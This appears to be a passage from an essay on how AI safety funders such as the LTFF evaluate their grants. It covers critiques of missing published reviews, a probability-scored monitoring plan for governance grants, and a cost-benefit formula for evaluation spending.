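The same manager agreed that the LTFF should publish more retrospective reviews, thought this should probably be a priority for the second half of 2024, and listed seven areas worth reviewing, including technical safety, governance and programs to train new researchers. The fund doesn't appear to have published such a review before it closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes the closure to the managers' other opportunities, legal complications and the limits of full-time grantmaking, not to the results of past grants. Now closed,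 the fund will provide no further evidence on whether its decisions improved.

### How few assessments funders have published

In 2022 an anonymous entrant in a contest for criticism of effective altruism found that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants but had never published an assessment of them. Two related programs, EA Grants and Community Building Grants, hadn't published assessments of their grants either. The critic argued that, as a result, nobody knew much about basic questions such as whether grants to individuals work better than grants to established organizations.

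The critic repeated the finding in a comment on *Review of Past Grants*, and another commenter pointed to Sempere's 2021 review of early LTFF grants. The critic hadn't known about that review, but replied that it covered only about two dozen grants from one fund. The LTFF has since described the outcomes of three more. So the finding was slightly too strong, but the main complaint holds.

One grantmaker responded that they were "quite sad" about the shortage, and that better public reviews would be among their first priorities if they had more time. The regret seems sincere, but grantmakers have kept spending their time on other things. A commenter on the 2022 criticism suggested that this is because people who can evaluate grants well can usually make them too, and tend to prefer making them.

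The LTFF consulted progress reports when grantees reapplied, so its managers may have learned a good deal despite the lack of public assessments. But they left no record that their successors, other funders or donors could use.

### A monitoring plan for governance grants

In August 2026 the founder of an advisory firm for large donors argued that funders have little excuse for not monitoring AI governance work. Donors try hard to estimate what a grant might achieve, but few check what it achieved. The founder cited a finding by the Berlin think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

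Under the proposed plan, the donor and the grantee agree in writing, before any money is sent, on a handful of results that would count as success, and the grantee gives a probability for each. They score the whole list once a year, including the failures. The results should be changes in the world, such as a law passing, rather than meetings held or reports written. The adviser described a grantee that had reported making 20 policy recommendations and admitted only when pressed that governments had fully or partly adopted only 20% of them.

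A climate advocacy group agreed to such a plan in 2025. It gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a subsidy for government energy loans, a 60% chance of preserving tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power, and a 65% chance of seeing Congress pass a bill to speed up permits. The probabilities are meant to discourage both exaggeration and excessive caution, because a fundraiser who promises impressive results has to say how likely they are, and a group that gives every target a 95% chance probably chose easy ones.

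A donor couldn't judge the climate group's honesty from these three targets alone and would need to pool results across many grantees or several years. Even if the group's probabilities were right and the results were independent, it would have about a 10% chance of missing all three (0.75 × 0.40 × 0.35). Grantees also know the donor is deciding whether to fund them, so they may overstate their probabilities, as the reader suspected some of Open Philanthropy's investigators did.

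In the replies, one commenter made the plan more specific by using AI to draft indicators for AI governance groups, such as a named government report citing their research, a draft law using a definition from their work, or the number of people they had placed in government. The adviser objected that placement alone proves little, and described a group that boasted of placing the person who wrote a memo on AI safety for the US National Security Council. A week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

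The adviser estimated that a plan takes a grantee about half a day a year. Someone who had done this work inside an organization replied that it usually takes longer even for one funder, and much longer when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. The adviser agreed that funders should share indicators, but still thought scoring a list like the climate group's would take less than ten minutes. Both may be right, because agreeing on a good target takes longer than scoring it.

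The adviser sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in convincing donors they need it. Even so, the plan is cheap and would supply the written expectations and comparisons that most AI safety funders have not published. The plan can't show that a law would have failed without the grantee, or that the law made AI safer. The adviser concedes that monitoring won't settle disagreements over whether slowing AI development is good.

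### Reasons for not evaluating

The time required is a serious objection to reviewing small grants. A grantmaker who spends two days deciding on a $10,000 grant can't sensibly spend another two reviewing it. But a funder can review a sample, or use quicker methods. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants* suggested automatically sending grantees their original objectives, asking how well they had met them, and checking a random selection of the answers. The critic from 2022 doubted that grantees would be honest, and preferred to have an outsider check, even very quickly, whether each project had happened at all.

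Sempere kept most of the 2021 assessments private because publishing them might hurt grantees. That risk is a good reason to withhold names and individual verdicts, but not totals. A fund can report, for example, that 12 of 30 research stipends led to a finished project without identifying anyone.

A fund that makes few grants has more trouble publishing totals without breaking confidentiality, because readers could guess which grant a total describes. Longview Philanthropy's private AI fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, some of them for advocacy, according to *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers its report on those grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. Political work may need this discretion, but smaller donors and other funders lose the chance to learn from the report. The public record may also become less complete at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder.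 Other donors provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Berger wrote that its grants database generally left out such funding and that Open Philanthropy might drop the database altogether.

Some grantmakers defend failures by saying that hits-based giving expects them. That is a fair reply to a critic who has found one failed project, but a poor reason not to count successes and failures. One commenter on the video game argued that the approach makes sense only if the funder gets a hit every now and then. The same commenter proposed that funders label their long shots in advance, so that nobody can wait for the result before calling a grant a long shot or a sound investment.

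### When evaluation pays for itself

Commenters on the video game suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on evaluation, or between 2% and 8%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the evaluation improves the grants that remain. If a funder spends a share f of its budget on evaluation and the rest becomes more valuable by a share g, the evaluation pays when

(1 − f)(1 + g) > 1, or g > f/(1 − f)

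The remaining grants must become 2.04% more valuable at 2% (0.02/0.98) and 8.7% more valuable at 8%. The lower target looks easy to reach, because a funder would meet it by moving just over 2% of its grant money from projects that achieve nothing to projects of average value.

Several things could prevent this. The evaluator may not be able to tell which projects achieved nothing, especially if people disagree about strategy. Failed projects may have looked as promising beforehand as successful ones, so avoiding similar projects would gain nothing. The funder may ignore the findings or, like the LTFF, close before it can use them. The findings may also be wrong or out of date. If an evaluation has an even chance of making grants 6% better or 3% worse, the average gain is 1.5%, which is less than the evaluation costs.

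Because grantmakers are scarce, evaluation is harder to justify for a funder with more money than staff. If a team of five assigns one person to evaluation and the other four can't take over that person's grants, the team makes a fifth fewer grants, and those must be 25% more valuable on average to make up for it (0.20/0.80). Large funders should therefore look for evaluators who wouldn't otherwise be making grants, and use software for routine checks. They have the money, since 2% of the $157 million that Coefficient gave for technical AI safety in 2025 is about $3 million.

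Publication makes evaluation much easier to justify. For the LTFF, 2% would have been about $700,000. If Coefficient could use the findings too, that spending would pay for itself by making one year of Coefficient's technical safety grants, at the 2025 level, 0.45% more valuable. But the LTFF would have paid the whole cost while Coefficient got most of the benefit. This may be one reason funders publish so few evaluations, and it is a good argument for large funders to pay for reviews of smaller funders.

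### The Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports

The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised to be more open. When it launched in August 2026, it said it would publish its first quarterly report before the end of the year and asked people to judge it by those reports, not by its announcement. It promised that the reports would include totals by area, size and assessed impact, explanations of some representative grants, and how quickly it answers applicants. As of December 5, 2026, no report appeared to be public, but the deadline had not passed.

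EA Funds tells donors that the fund's team tracks the outcomes of applications. The first report can't contain many outcomes, because the oldest grants will be only a few months old, but it could record what the fund expects before the results are known. If the fund has made 15 grants, for example, it could publish how many projects it expects to finish within a year and how many it expects to attract users or further funding. These totals would not identify anyone, and by late 2027 donors could compare them with what happened and ask which of the fund's decisions had changed.
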